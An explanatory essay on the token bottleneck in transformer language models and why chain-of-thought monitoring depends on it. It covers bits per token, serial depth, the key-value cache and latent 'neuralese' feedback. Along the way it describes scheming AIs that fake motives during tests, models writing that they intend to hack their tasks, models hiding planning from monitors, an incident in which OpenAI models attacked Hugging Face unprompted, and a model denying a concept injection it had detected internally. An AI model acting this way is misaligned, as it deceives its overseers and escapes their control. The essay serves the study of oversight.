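# The token bottleneck in language models as a limit on serial reasoning

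## How a model's work passes from one token to the next

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose a token, the network computes many thousands of numbers, which it reduces to a single choice. On the next step, that token goes in at the bottom of the network without the numbers behind the choice, a restriction called the token bottleneck.

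Safety researchers care about the token bottleneck for two reasons. It may limit how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and it may be why people can follow a model's longer reasoning at all. If both are true, a network without the bottleneck would be more capable but harder to oversee, and it could more easily plan unobserved.

### One step of generation

The process is easiest to follow in a model whose dimensions are public, such as the two that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes. Anyone can download these models, and both are transformers, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Suppose the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, is answering a question about a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. So far it has written "9:40 plus one hour is 10:", and it must now produce the next token.

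Software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which here has 201,088 entries. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. Each entry has an embedding, a list of 2,880 numbers learned in training and stored as a row in a table. At the bottom of the network, the model only looks up each token's embedding.

The embedding is the starting value of the hidden state (also called the residual stream), a vector of 2,880 numbers that passes through the model's 36 layers at that position in the text. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector, which changes the numbers but not how many there are. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward part processes each position separately. In gpt-oss-120b, the feed-forward part consists of 128 small networks, called experts, and each token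 passes through four of them.

Positions exchange information through attention. Each layer uses the hidden state at each position to compute three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. At the end of the train sentence, much of the weight might fall on "9:40" and "one hour". Every layer of gpt-oss-120b runs 64 of these comparisons in parallel. Half the layers cover only the most recent 128 tokens, and the other half cover all the text so far. The keys and values at earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again.

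In symbols, let $x_t$ be the token at position $t$, $E$ the embedding table, and $h_t^{(\ell)}$ the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_t^{(0)} = E[x_t], \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + F_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $\ell$ together. The superscripts are the important part. Layer 20 at the current position can draw on what layer 19 produced at any earlier position, but nothing on the right-hand side comes from a higher layer. Inside the network, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text. It never moves down.

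At the top, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a second table. This gives a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The token "40" might get a probability of 97 per cent. Sampling then draws one token according to these probabilities. The whole computation, from embeddings to probabilities, is one forward pass.

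The software adds the new token to the text, and the next forward pass begins by looking up its embedding. The embedding for "40" is the same whether the model gave that token a probability of 97 per cent, sampled it despite a low probability, or received it from a person. Anything else the top layer's hidden state held about the train does not reach the bottom layer of the next pass. What each layer stored in the cache remains available, but only to the same layer at later positions. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, describes two losses at this point. The model compresses the hidden state into a distribution over tokens, and sampling then keeps only one of those tokens. Because the model computes 201,088 probabilities from 2,880 numbers, sampling must account for nearly all of the loss.

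### Chain of thought, and why developers read it

This cycle lets a model use its own text as scratch paper. If it has to give the train's arrival time immediately, the forward passes that produce the answer must do the whole calculation. If it first writes that 85 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes, and then that 9:40 plus an hour is 10:40, later passes can start from 10:40 and add the remaining 25 minutes to get 11:05. The text that a model writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought.

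Researchers first got models to write out their reasoning by asking for it in the prompt. Developers of reasoning models now train for it with reinforcement learning. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and training strengthens whatever tended to lead to good answers. The gpt-oss models put their chain of thought in a separate channel from the answer. An instruction sets their reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and higher effort produces longer chains. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b got 56.3 per cent right at low effort and 95.8 per cent at high, without tools. OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average.

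*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for reading these chains. Its roughly forty authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. When training rewards only the final result, the chain may contain things that the model's answers would not show, such as an intention to cheat. Models that exploit flaws in their tasks have often written that they intend to do so, in phrases like "Let's hack". An automated monitor can flag such a passage, and the developer can then block the action or investigate. Reading the chain also exposes bad tests, such as those that a model has recognised as tests.

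Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that chain-of-thought monitoring is one of the methods companies use to catch unauthorised actions by AI agents. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that a visible chain also has a more everyday use, helping developers and customers see why a model failed to follow an instruction.

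The chain of thought is not a full record of what the network computed, and Korbak and colleagues do not treat it as one, but they give two reasons why it may still be informative. A model cannot do some tasks without thinking out loud, and on others it tends to think out loud even when it does not have to. The tendency could fade if training changed or if a model detected that it was being monitored. The need is more likely to last because it comes from the way information moves through a transformer, which is where the token bottleneck arises.

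### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Only the sampled token returns to the bottom of the network. The hidden states at the top of one forward pass do not enter the first layer of the next.
2. A token carries few bits, fewer than twenty, while a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers.
3. One forward pass does a limited number of dependent steps, because each layer has to wait for the one below and the number of layers is fixed.
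4. So a model that needs a longer run of steps must write its intermediate results down, and it writes them in words that people can read.
5. Removing the bottleneck, by sending hidden states back to the lower layers, would lift the limit on unwritten reasoning and end the exposure together.

A model with something to hide would therefore gain from the change. The main worry is scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word for an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer would also fake the motives its developers want whenever they tested for its real ones, so they might learn very little from its good behaviour on those tests.

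A chain of thought is useful against a scheming model only if the scheming takes so much reasoning that the model has to write some of it down. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, especially those involving planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of the company. They leave open whether the worst harms do require difficult reasoning.

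### Bits and steps

Two well-known statements of the argument appeared within a few months of each other in 2025, and they put the weight in different places.

The April statement comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional AI company, OpenBrain. In the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain gives its models a "higher-bandwidth thought process" by feeding the hidden state back to the early layers of the network, so a model can carry its reasoning forward without reducing it to text. This is latent feedback, and reasoning in these hidden-state vectors is informally called neuralese. *AI 2027* compares an ordinary model to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing notes to know what is going on.

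*AI 2027* notes that a model must put information into tokens when a chain of reasoning needs more serial operations than the model has layers, but it focuses on how little information each token holds. A token holds about as much as one number in a hidden state, and feeding the whole vector back into the model could transmit over 1,000 times more. As a side effect, the reasoning is no longer readable, so researchers in the story have to ask the model to summarise its own thoughts or try to interpret the vectors with weak tools. *AI 2027* also allows that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misaligned models much easier to notice.

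The argument in the July statement from Korbak and colleagues does not depend on how much information a token holds. It rests on a diagram of the transformer with one node for each layer at each position and arrows for the routes between them. Two highlighted nodes are connected only through a token that the model has written. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought at some point.

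Kokotajlo is an author of both documents, but they make separate arguments about different quantities, bandwidth and serial depth. Bandwidth is how many bits a route can carry from one step to the next. Serial depth is the length of the longest run of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. For example, a treasure hunt in a thousand-page book, where each page gives only the number of the next page to open, needs little bandwidth but can have high serial depth. The reader carries only one page number at a time, about ten bits, but the hunt may take hundreds of look-ups, and each must wait for the one before. A witness who has seen a face and may describe it in only one word is limited by bandwidth, because the task takes very few steps but one word can't carry enough detail.

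Engineers can also change the number of bits in a token without changing the number of serial steps that produce it, or the reverse. A vocabulary a thousand times larger would add about ten bits to each token but no steps to a forward pass. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before producing each token, which adds steps without adding bits to the token. Kahn reports that OpenAI used this technique in part of its Astra model, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the July paper, described that limit in terms of steps and did not mention bits. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

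Latent feedback changes both, which is probably why people so often treat the two claims as one. The vector fed back is far larger than a token, and it lets a series of steps continue from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next without a written word in between. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes this second effect as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. In an ordinary transformer the count restarts with each token, but it continues across tokens if the model feeds back hidden states that nobody can read.

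Premises 1 and 3 together make writing necessary for long reasoning. Premise 2 makes the writing inefficient, which gives developers a motive to get rid of it. That motive would weaken if a token's few bits were plenty for most reasoning, but long reasoning would still require writing. Writing would be less necessary if a single forward pass had room for a long plan, however few bits a token carried. Neither premise 2 nor premise 3 settles whether people can understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues base their case for that on training, because a model that has learned from human text tends to use words roughly as people do. They add that nothing in the architecture stops a model from giving its tokens meanings of its own.

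## How many bits a token carries, and how many a hidden state holds

Premise 2 compares a token of fewer than twenty bits with a hidden state of thousands of numbers. The token's figure is a maximum, and most tokens carry far less information. The hidden state's figure is the memory it takes up, which may be far more than the information the rest of the network can extract from it.

### The ceiling

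One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight options takes three bits, since each bit halves the remaining options, and picking one of $V$ options takes $\log_2 V$ bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can therefore carry at most 16.6 bits, and a token from gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary of 201,088 can carry at most 17.6.

The sum comes out exactly for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries and an embedding table of 302 million numbers. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, prints the model's layers with the precise dimensions: 262,144 tokens, each with an embedding of 1,152 numbers. Since 262,144 is $2^{18}$, a token carries at most 18 bits. The model's weights come in a 16-bit format, and a hidden state in the same format takes up

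$$1{,}152 \times 16 = 18{,}432 \text{ bits},$$

which is the ceiling of exactly 1,024 tokens.

Most statements of the bandwidth argument rest on this kind of calculation. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers, a ratio of roughly 2,700. It treats reliance on language as a limit on what a model can express. The ratio of over 1,000 in *AI 2027* comes from the same reasoning.

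### Most reasoning tokens carry less than one bit

A token reaches $\log_2 V$ bits only if every entry in the vocabulary is equally likely. Otherwise the average information in the choice is the entropy of the model's probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

In the train problem, the model gave "40" a probability of 97 per cent, and anyone who had followed the sentence could have guessed it. If one other token had the remaining 3 per cent, the entropy would be about 0.2 bits.

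Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this in real chains of thought. They had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, answer the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. Just over half the tokens had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning, 0.672 is 0.97 bits, so four tokens in five carried less than one bit, against a ceiling of about 17 bits. The lower four fifths can add at most about 0.3 bits to the average entropy per token, so even if the top fifth averaged 3 bits each, the overall average would stay below one bit.

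The few uncertain tokens include words such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which had the highest average entropy. Word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain tokens forks, because the reasoning can go several ways from there. To test the idea, they varied the randomness of sampling separately for forks and for other tokens. Reducing randomness at the forks lowered AIME scores much more than reducing it elsewhere. Increasing it at the forks improved scores, while increasing it at other tokens could turn the text into nonsense.

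Training showed the same imbalance. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning on only the top fifth of tokens scored 56.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME, against 45.6 per cent when trained on all tokens. Training on only the other four fifths did much worse. This result shows which tokens are useful for training, and a token can matter to the reasoning without being useful in that way. Still, both experiments suggest that the model makes its real choices at a small share of the tokens.

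Reinforcement learning did not push the rest of the text towards the ceiling either. In a 14-billion-parameter model, more than 86 per cent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy before training were still in that fifth afterwards. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the model learned from human text and to the need for fluent language, which fixes most words once a sentence has begun. A model that gave up fluency could put more information into each token, but people would struggle to read what it wrote.

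### What a network can get out of a vector

The nominal size of the hidden state needs a correction too. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, and the figure of 18,432 bits assumes that later layers can tell all of them apart, in all 1,152 positions, in every combination. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, write the capacity of one vector in a more careful form,

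$$C = d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B,$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that can vary usefully and $B$ is the number of values a reader can distinguish in each. If Gemma's state had 300 useful coordinates with four distinguishable levels, it would hold 600 bits, about a thirtieth of the nominal figure. That would still be plenty compared with a token. Eighteen coordinates that a reader could only tell apart as on or off would match the token's ceiling.

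In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much a trained language model can read from one vector. They froze the model's weights and put one adjustable vector at the start of the input, where a token's embedding would go. They then tuned the vector's numbers, separately for each text, until the model reproduced that text. They counted a text as recovered if the model predicted at least 99 per cent of its tokens correctly.

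They also measured the information gain, which is how many fewer bits the model needs to specify the text once it has the vector. This measure excludes the help that a model gets from knowing English. The results for some of the models were as follows.

| Model | Book text recovered (tokens) | Random words recovered (tokens) | Information gain on book text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 |
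| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 |

For Llama-3.2-1B, the vector consists of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers, or 32,768 bits. The measured gain is about 6.5 per cent of that. It was nearly the same for random words (2,265 bits) as for book text, which suggests that it depends on the vector and the model that reads it, not on the text. The model matters a great deal, since Pythia-1.4B, an older model with a vector of the same size, had little more than a third of the gain.

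These vectors came from a long search for values that would make the model output a given text. Ordinary generation involves no such search, so the experiment measures how much information a network can extract from a specially prepared vector. It doesn't show how much information a model puts into its own hidden states.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) tested how much of a passage can be recovered from a single hidden state. Badger took the top-layer state at the last token of a 512-token passage, froze the network that produced it, and trained a second network to reconstruct the passage from that vector. The second network got 5.0 per cent of the tokens right when the first was a small transformer trained to predict the next token, and 4.7 per cent when it was an untrained transformer. When the transformer was instead trained for reconstruction from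 the start, accuracy reached 43 per cent, and with another architecture it reached 92 per cent. The vectors could therefore hold much of the passage, but next-token training had not led the network to store it there. Larger models, including versions of Llama and Qwen3, did only modestly better. Earlier work had recovered prompts from hidden states quite accurately, but Badger suspects that its short inputs, of 64 tokens or fewer, made the task easier.

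Badger's explanation is that predicting one token usually requires knowing only a few earlier ones. A transformer can also look back at the earlier text through attention, so it has little need to copy all of it into every state.

A third method gives a similar picture. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) converted the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B into binary strings and estimated their entropy across 262,144 passages. The entropy at each layer rose as the preceding text got longer, then levelled off. Deeper layers levelled off at a higher entropy and after more text. The researchers interpret the plateau as a fixed bandwidth for each layer, beyond which the layer drops or distorts older information. The method gave correct estimates on artificial data whose entropy was known. On real hidden states, it estimates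 how varied the states are, but later layers may use only part of that variety.

The two corrections have opposite effects. For Llama-3.2-1B, the vector's nominal size equals the maximum capacity of 1,931 tokens. Using the 2,120 bits that the model could read instead of the nominal size lowers this to about 125 tokens. But if a typical reasoning token carries less than one bit, as in Qwen3-8B, the ratio rises above 2,000. The numbers come from different models and the vector was specially prepared, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. The familiar factor of a thousand or more may be about right, though not for the reason usually given.

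### Information and finished computation

There is a stranger problem with counting bits. In an ordinary transformer, the weights and the text so far completely fix the hidden state. Sampling is the only random step, and its outcome goes into the text. Anyone with the weights and the text can run the forward pass again and get the same vector, apart from small rounding differences between machines. In the sense that Claude Shannon gave the word in 1948, information is what reduces a receiver's uncertainty, and here no uncertainty is left:

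$$H\left(h_t^{(\ell)} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t\right) = 0 .$$

To a receiver who already has the text and the weights, the hidden state adds zero bits.

The general rule is the data-processing inequality. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it for any data $X$, any function $f$ and any quantity $Y$ that one might want to know:

$$I(f(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

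Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Let $X$ be the text, $f$ the network with its weights fixed, and $Y$ the train's arrival time. The hidden state can't contain more information about the arrival time than the text did.

Returning the hidden state to the bottom of the network would not give the next pass any information that the text and weights lacked. This also holds for a chain of returned states, since each is still a function of the weights and the tokens before it. An investigator who kept the weights and a record of the tokens could therefore recompute every hidden state afterwards, but would still have to work out what the numbers meant.

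The token bottleneck may still limit a model despite the inequality, because Shannon's measure assumes a receiver with unlimited time to compute, and the first few layers of a forward pass have almost none. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's sense, the messages already contain the opponent's plans, because enough computation would decrypt them. But someone who can't do that computation can't learn the plans until the messages are decrypted.

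Their replacement measure counts only what a limited reader can use. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods the reader is able to run. The reader's remaining uncertainty about $Y$, given $X$, is the average surprise of the best method in that set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

The usable information in $X$ is how far $X$ lowers that uncertainty compared with having no data at all:

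$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If the set contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information again. For a smaller set, processing the data first can increase it.

Suppose a prompt asks for the smaller prime factor of 8,051. The number determines the answer, so 83 adds no Shannon information once the reader has seen 8,051. But if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only functions that the first three layers of a network can compute, 8,051 may provide almost no usable information about the factor, while "83" provides all of it. In that case, factoring makes the information usable without adding any Shannon information.

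Xu and colleagues say that their measure of usable information violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that there is no violation, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity that does not have to obey it.

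Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, collect other cases in which Shannon's measure doesn't count what computation adds. The game-playing program AlphaZero used only the rules and a short training algorithm, without any human games, to produce a large network that plays better than any person, yet by the classical measures it had learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the amount of information in an object depends on how much computing its observer can do.

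In a transformer, then, the narrow channel loses results the model has already computed. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can make up for the loss: it can write its intermediate state out as tokens, or it can recompute that state at the next position. Recomputing a result that took 20 of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers leaves only 16 layers to build on it. The key-value cache reduces this problem, but only for the upper layers.

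Bits are a poor measure of that loss, because a short result passes through the bottleneck whole however much work produced it. The token "83" fits within 18 bits even if finding it took a year. The bottleneck becomes a problem when the useful result is itself large, such as a set of half-explored possibilities or a detailed estimate of how likely each one is.

*Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage over many rounds. Versions that pick definite tokens after each round pass on only one token at each position and lose the model's scores for the alternatives. The paper proves that versions which pass on continuous values can represent strictly more. The proof concerns what such a model could express and doesn't show how often the extra precision would help.

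Passing on more bits may help less than one would expect from the raw numbers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives two possible replies to the complaint about lost bits. Tokens might divide the space of hidden states along the distinctions that matter, so that the discarded information is superfluous. Starting fresh at each token might also let the early layers specialise in processing words, without having to sort through everything the top layers had accumulated. The essay still calls it implausible that the best medium of thought for a machine built on large vectors would be symbols for speech sounds. Badger's result gives the first reply some support, because it shows that an ordinary hidden state holds little of the text. It is weaker evidence about partial results, which a test of text recovery would not detect.

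### Ten thousand tokens

A chain of thought can carry more than the 18-bit maximum of a single Gemma token. Ten thousand tokens could carry up to 180,000 bits, nearly the nominal size of ten hidden states, and all of them remain in the text for later passes to use. At the entropies measured in Qwen3-8B, the same number of tokens would carry under 10,000 bits. Extrapolating from their results, Kuratov and colleagues estimate that all 120,000 or so tokens of *The Hobbit* would fit into 128 input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of prose would fill about eleven vectors.

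Delivering this as text takes 10,000 forward passes. At token 5,000, only half the text exists, and the next pass receives just one new token from the pass before it. If the model fed its hidden state back into the next pass each time, the same 10,000 steps would transmit a nominal 184 million bits. At the ceiling of 18 bits per token, transmitting the full nominal content of one Gemma hidden state as text would take 1,024 passes, each through all 26 layers.

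Whether the delay matters depends on how much information each step needs from the previous one. One token is more than enough for each step of the treasure hunt. If each step of a task needed 2,000 bits from the previous one, the model would have to write at least 112 tokens between steps, and many more in ordinary English.

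## What the cache passes on without words

The next step receives more than the sampled token. Each layer also attends to the keys and values it stored at earlier positions, thousands of numbers per position. This is the most serious objection to premise 2, because a channel that already carries so much between steps doesn't seem narrow.

### The size of the cache

The cache starts to fill before the model writes anything. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes prefill, when the model processes the prompt, from decoding, when it generates new tokens one at a time. In both stages, every token adds keys and values at each attention layer, so the cache grows in proportion to the text's length.

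*Minima-KV* (2026) gives a formula for the number of bytes that each token adds:

$$m = 2 \, L \, H_{kv} \, d_h \, s .$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers that keep keys and values, $H_{kv}$ is how many pairs of them a layer keeps for each token, $d_h$ is the length of each vector, and $s$ is the number of bytes per number. The 2 counts the key and the value separately. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, and each keeps one pair of vectors of length 256. In a 16-bit format, a token adds

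$$2 \times 26 \times 1 \times 256 \times 2 = 26{,}624 \text{ bytes},$$

or 212,992 bits. The token itself carries at most 18 bits, almost 12,000 times less. The cache entry is also more than eleven times the nominal size of a hidden state, because every layer contributes to it.

Larger models store more per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 516 kilobytes per token for LLaMA-3.1 405B, 327 for Qwen-2.5 72B, and 70 for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its keys and values. The cache takes up a lot of memory, so developers also limit how long entries last. In Gemma 3, Google DeepMind used five layers with a short window for every global layer, which covers the whole text. The 1B model has a window of 512 tokens, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 22 short-window layers and four global ones. Once a token is outside the window, only the global layers still hold its keys and values,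 so its share of the cache falls to 4,096 bytes.

After 10,000 tokens, Gemma's cache holds about 420 million bits. Feeding the hidden state back after each token would have transmitted a nominal 184 million bits in total.

In each forward pass, a layer gets only a summary of the cache. Each of Gemma's layers compares four queries with the stored keys and gets back four weighted averages of the values, or 1,024 numbers in total. Across 26 layers, that is 26,624 numbers per forward pass, about 23 times as many as one hidden state contains. These are again nominal sizes, and the network can probably use only a small fraction of the bits. But even one per cent of the bits would be more than 200 times what a token can carry.

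### Unwritten content does get through

The cache could be large and still hold little beyond the words themselves. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can pick up information from its earlier processing that the text does not contain. The researchers injected concepts into the internal states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at an earlier part of its context, without changing the text, and then asked the model about the injection. The model denied it in its sampled answers, but when the researchers converted the hidden states at intermediate layers into token probabilities, they found clear signs that the model had detected an injection and could identify the concept. These signs faded in the last few layers. Sensitivity to the injection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt gave the model accurate information about how such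 introspection could work.

The words did not contain the concept, so the later positions must have got it from the cache. In this case the researchers had put it there, but models also store their own results in the cache. *Reading Between the Dots* found that the answers to two problems could be swapped by swapping their cache entries at positions where the model had written only meaningless filler.

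So the objection is right about quantity. A model can work something out at one position, leave it unwritten, and use it at another.

### Level or upward, never down

However, the cache limits which layers can use an earlier result. Later positions can read a key and value only at the layer that stored them, so information passes between positions within the same layer. Because each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, this information moves from one layer's hidden state at an earlier position to the next layer's hidden state at a later position.

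The cache has no entry for the top layer's hidden state. *When Hidden States Drift* (2026) describes this gap in the context of speculative decoding, where a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and a larger model checks them. The keys and values at layer $\ell+1$ are a simple function of the hidden state at layer $\ell$, but a network of $L$ layers has no layer $L+1$ to compute them from its top hidden state. Earlier work had found that the top layer carries the strongest signal about upcoming tokens.

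Wang and colleagues, in their paper on the full-bandwidth transformer, give the general rule. When the model computes layer $\ell$ at position $t$, the states it can reach at earlier positions are

$$\mathcal{R}(t,\ell) = \{(t',\ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}.$$

A network with four layers and three positions is small enough to write out in full. Each cell in the table lists the layers whose results it can use from earlier positions, and the bottom row shows the network's input.

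| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | none | layers 1–3 at position 1 | layers 1–3 at positions 1 and 2 |
| Layer 3 | none | layers 1–2 at position 1 | layers 1–2 at positions 1 and 2 |
| Layer 2 | none | layer 1 at position 1 | layer 1 at positions 1 and 2 |
| Layer 1 | none | only the embedding of token 1 | only the embeddings of tokens 1 and 2 |
| Input | token 1, from the prompt | **token 2, sampled from layer 4 at position 1** | **token 3, sampled from layer 4 at position 2** |

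At position 3, layer 4 can reach six of the eight earlier states, and layer 1 can reach none. Layer 4's results at positions 1 and 2 appear only in the bottom row, each as a single token. The whole grid has 48 pairs of a state and one at an earlier position. The cache connects 18 of these pairs. In the other 30, information from the earlier state can reach the later one only by going up through the top layer and returning as a token.

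Suppose that layer 30 of gpt-oss-120b computes the train's arrival time, 11:05, while the model is still writing "10:40". If the question also asks which connection the passenger can catch, later positions can build on the arrival time only in layers 31 to 36. A partial answer from layer 33 is available only from layer 34 on, whether at the next position or a hundred positions later. Once the model has written "11:05", the time enters at the first layer and all 36 layers can work with it.

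Wang and colleagues call unwritten results "depth-frozen" for this reason. They also tested how much information about the past is available to the lower layers. They gave a one-billion-parameter model short texts that stated a required count and a completed count, followed by irrelevant updates and a final colon. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the hidden state at the colon whether the counts matched. At the bottom of the network, the classifier did little better than guessing, which was certain in advance because the colon's embedding is the same in every text. More usefully, they found that the model needed several layers to reconstruct the answer from the cache. When they fed in the preceding top-layer state along with the colon, the classifier was right 99.6 per cent of the time at the bottom. They caution that finding a fact in a hidden state with a classifier does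 not show that the model uses it.

The formula assumes that every layer can attend to the whole text, so its result is too high for many models. In Gemma, only layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 can. A result first computed in layer 24 can reach later tokens only through layers 25 and 26, which each have a window of 512 tokens. After roughly a thousand tokens, the model can no longer access that result unless it has written it down.

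The restriction exists because it makes training fast. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, one layer at a time, so when layer 1 is working on the third token, the top layer has not yet produced anything for the first. During decoding, the top layer has finished with every earlier token before the next pass begins. Wang and colleagues argue for latent feedback on the grounds that the restriction has no benefit during decoding.

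### Can the text replace the cache?

A different reply holds that the cache passes on nothing at all. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe generation as the repeated use of one function $\mathcal{M}$ on a growing sequence of tokens:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k).$$

$S_0$ is the user's input, and $\oplus$ means that the software appends the new token to the end. The random number used in sampling is treated as part of the call, so that $\mathcal{M}$ is an exact function. On this view, only the tokens persist from one cycle to the next. The cache saves time, but the model could recompute everything in it from the text.

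Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. These words are enough to continue the work, but they may leave out the thinking that produced them and may include private abbreviations.

Levy and colleagues make the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 can use those numbers to compute 42, but they don't show how it computed any of them. Another program could write down only every second number and recompute the rest each time, and a third could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it. They conclude that reasoning tokens are a state to compute from, and that people are wrong to assume the tokens explain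 the computation.

A standard transformer's cache can indeed be recomputed from the text, and services often do this when a user returns to an old conversation whose cache has been discarded. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) nevertheless treats the cache as the system's exact internal state, because the next state depends only on the current cache and the incoming token. The two descriptions are compatible because the model produces the same outputs whether the cache is kept or rebuilt.

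A cache rebuilt from the text differs from the original if the original contains something that did not come from the text. If Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had rebuilt the cache from the words alone, the injected concept would have disappeared. In a model with latent feedback, reproducing the cache exactly requires replaying the tokens one by one rather than processing the text in a single ordinary pass.

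The whiteboard comparison also leaves out most of what attention does. A person who walks in with an empty memory has only the words on the board, while a transformer also has every intermediate result its layers computed at earlier positions, whether cached or recomputed. In a closer comparison, the person would have notes from every earlier visit, but how much they could read would depend on how far into the current visit they were. Four seconds in, they could read only what they had noted in the first three seconds of earlier visits. The conclusion they reached in the tenth second would be available only as the word on the board.

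Nor does recomputing the cache make it readable, so it can carry reasoning that no reader of the text would notice.

### The dispute over attention

Commenters in online discussions of neuralese have disagreed about how much this matters. One asked whether attention already gives a transformer thousands of dimensions to work with, and how much it would gain from removing the token step. Another replied that it would gain a lot, because only the text is recurrent and the number of layers limits everything else. In a separate discussion, a commenter claimed that a model must rebuild its whole understanding of the context for every token. After someone pointed out the cache, the commenter withdrew the claim but still thought there was a bottleneck, because each pass adds only one token to the context.

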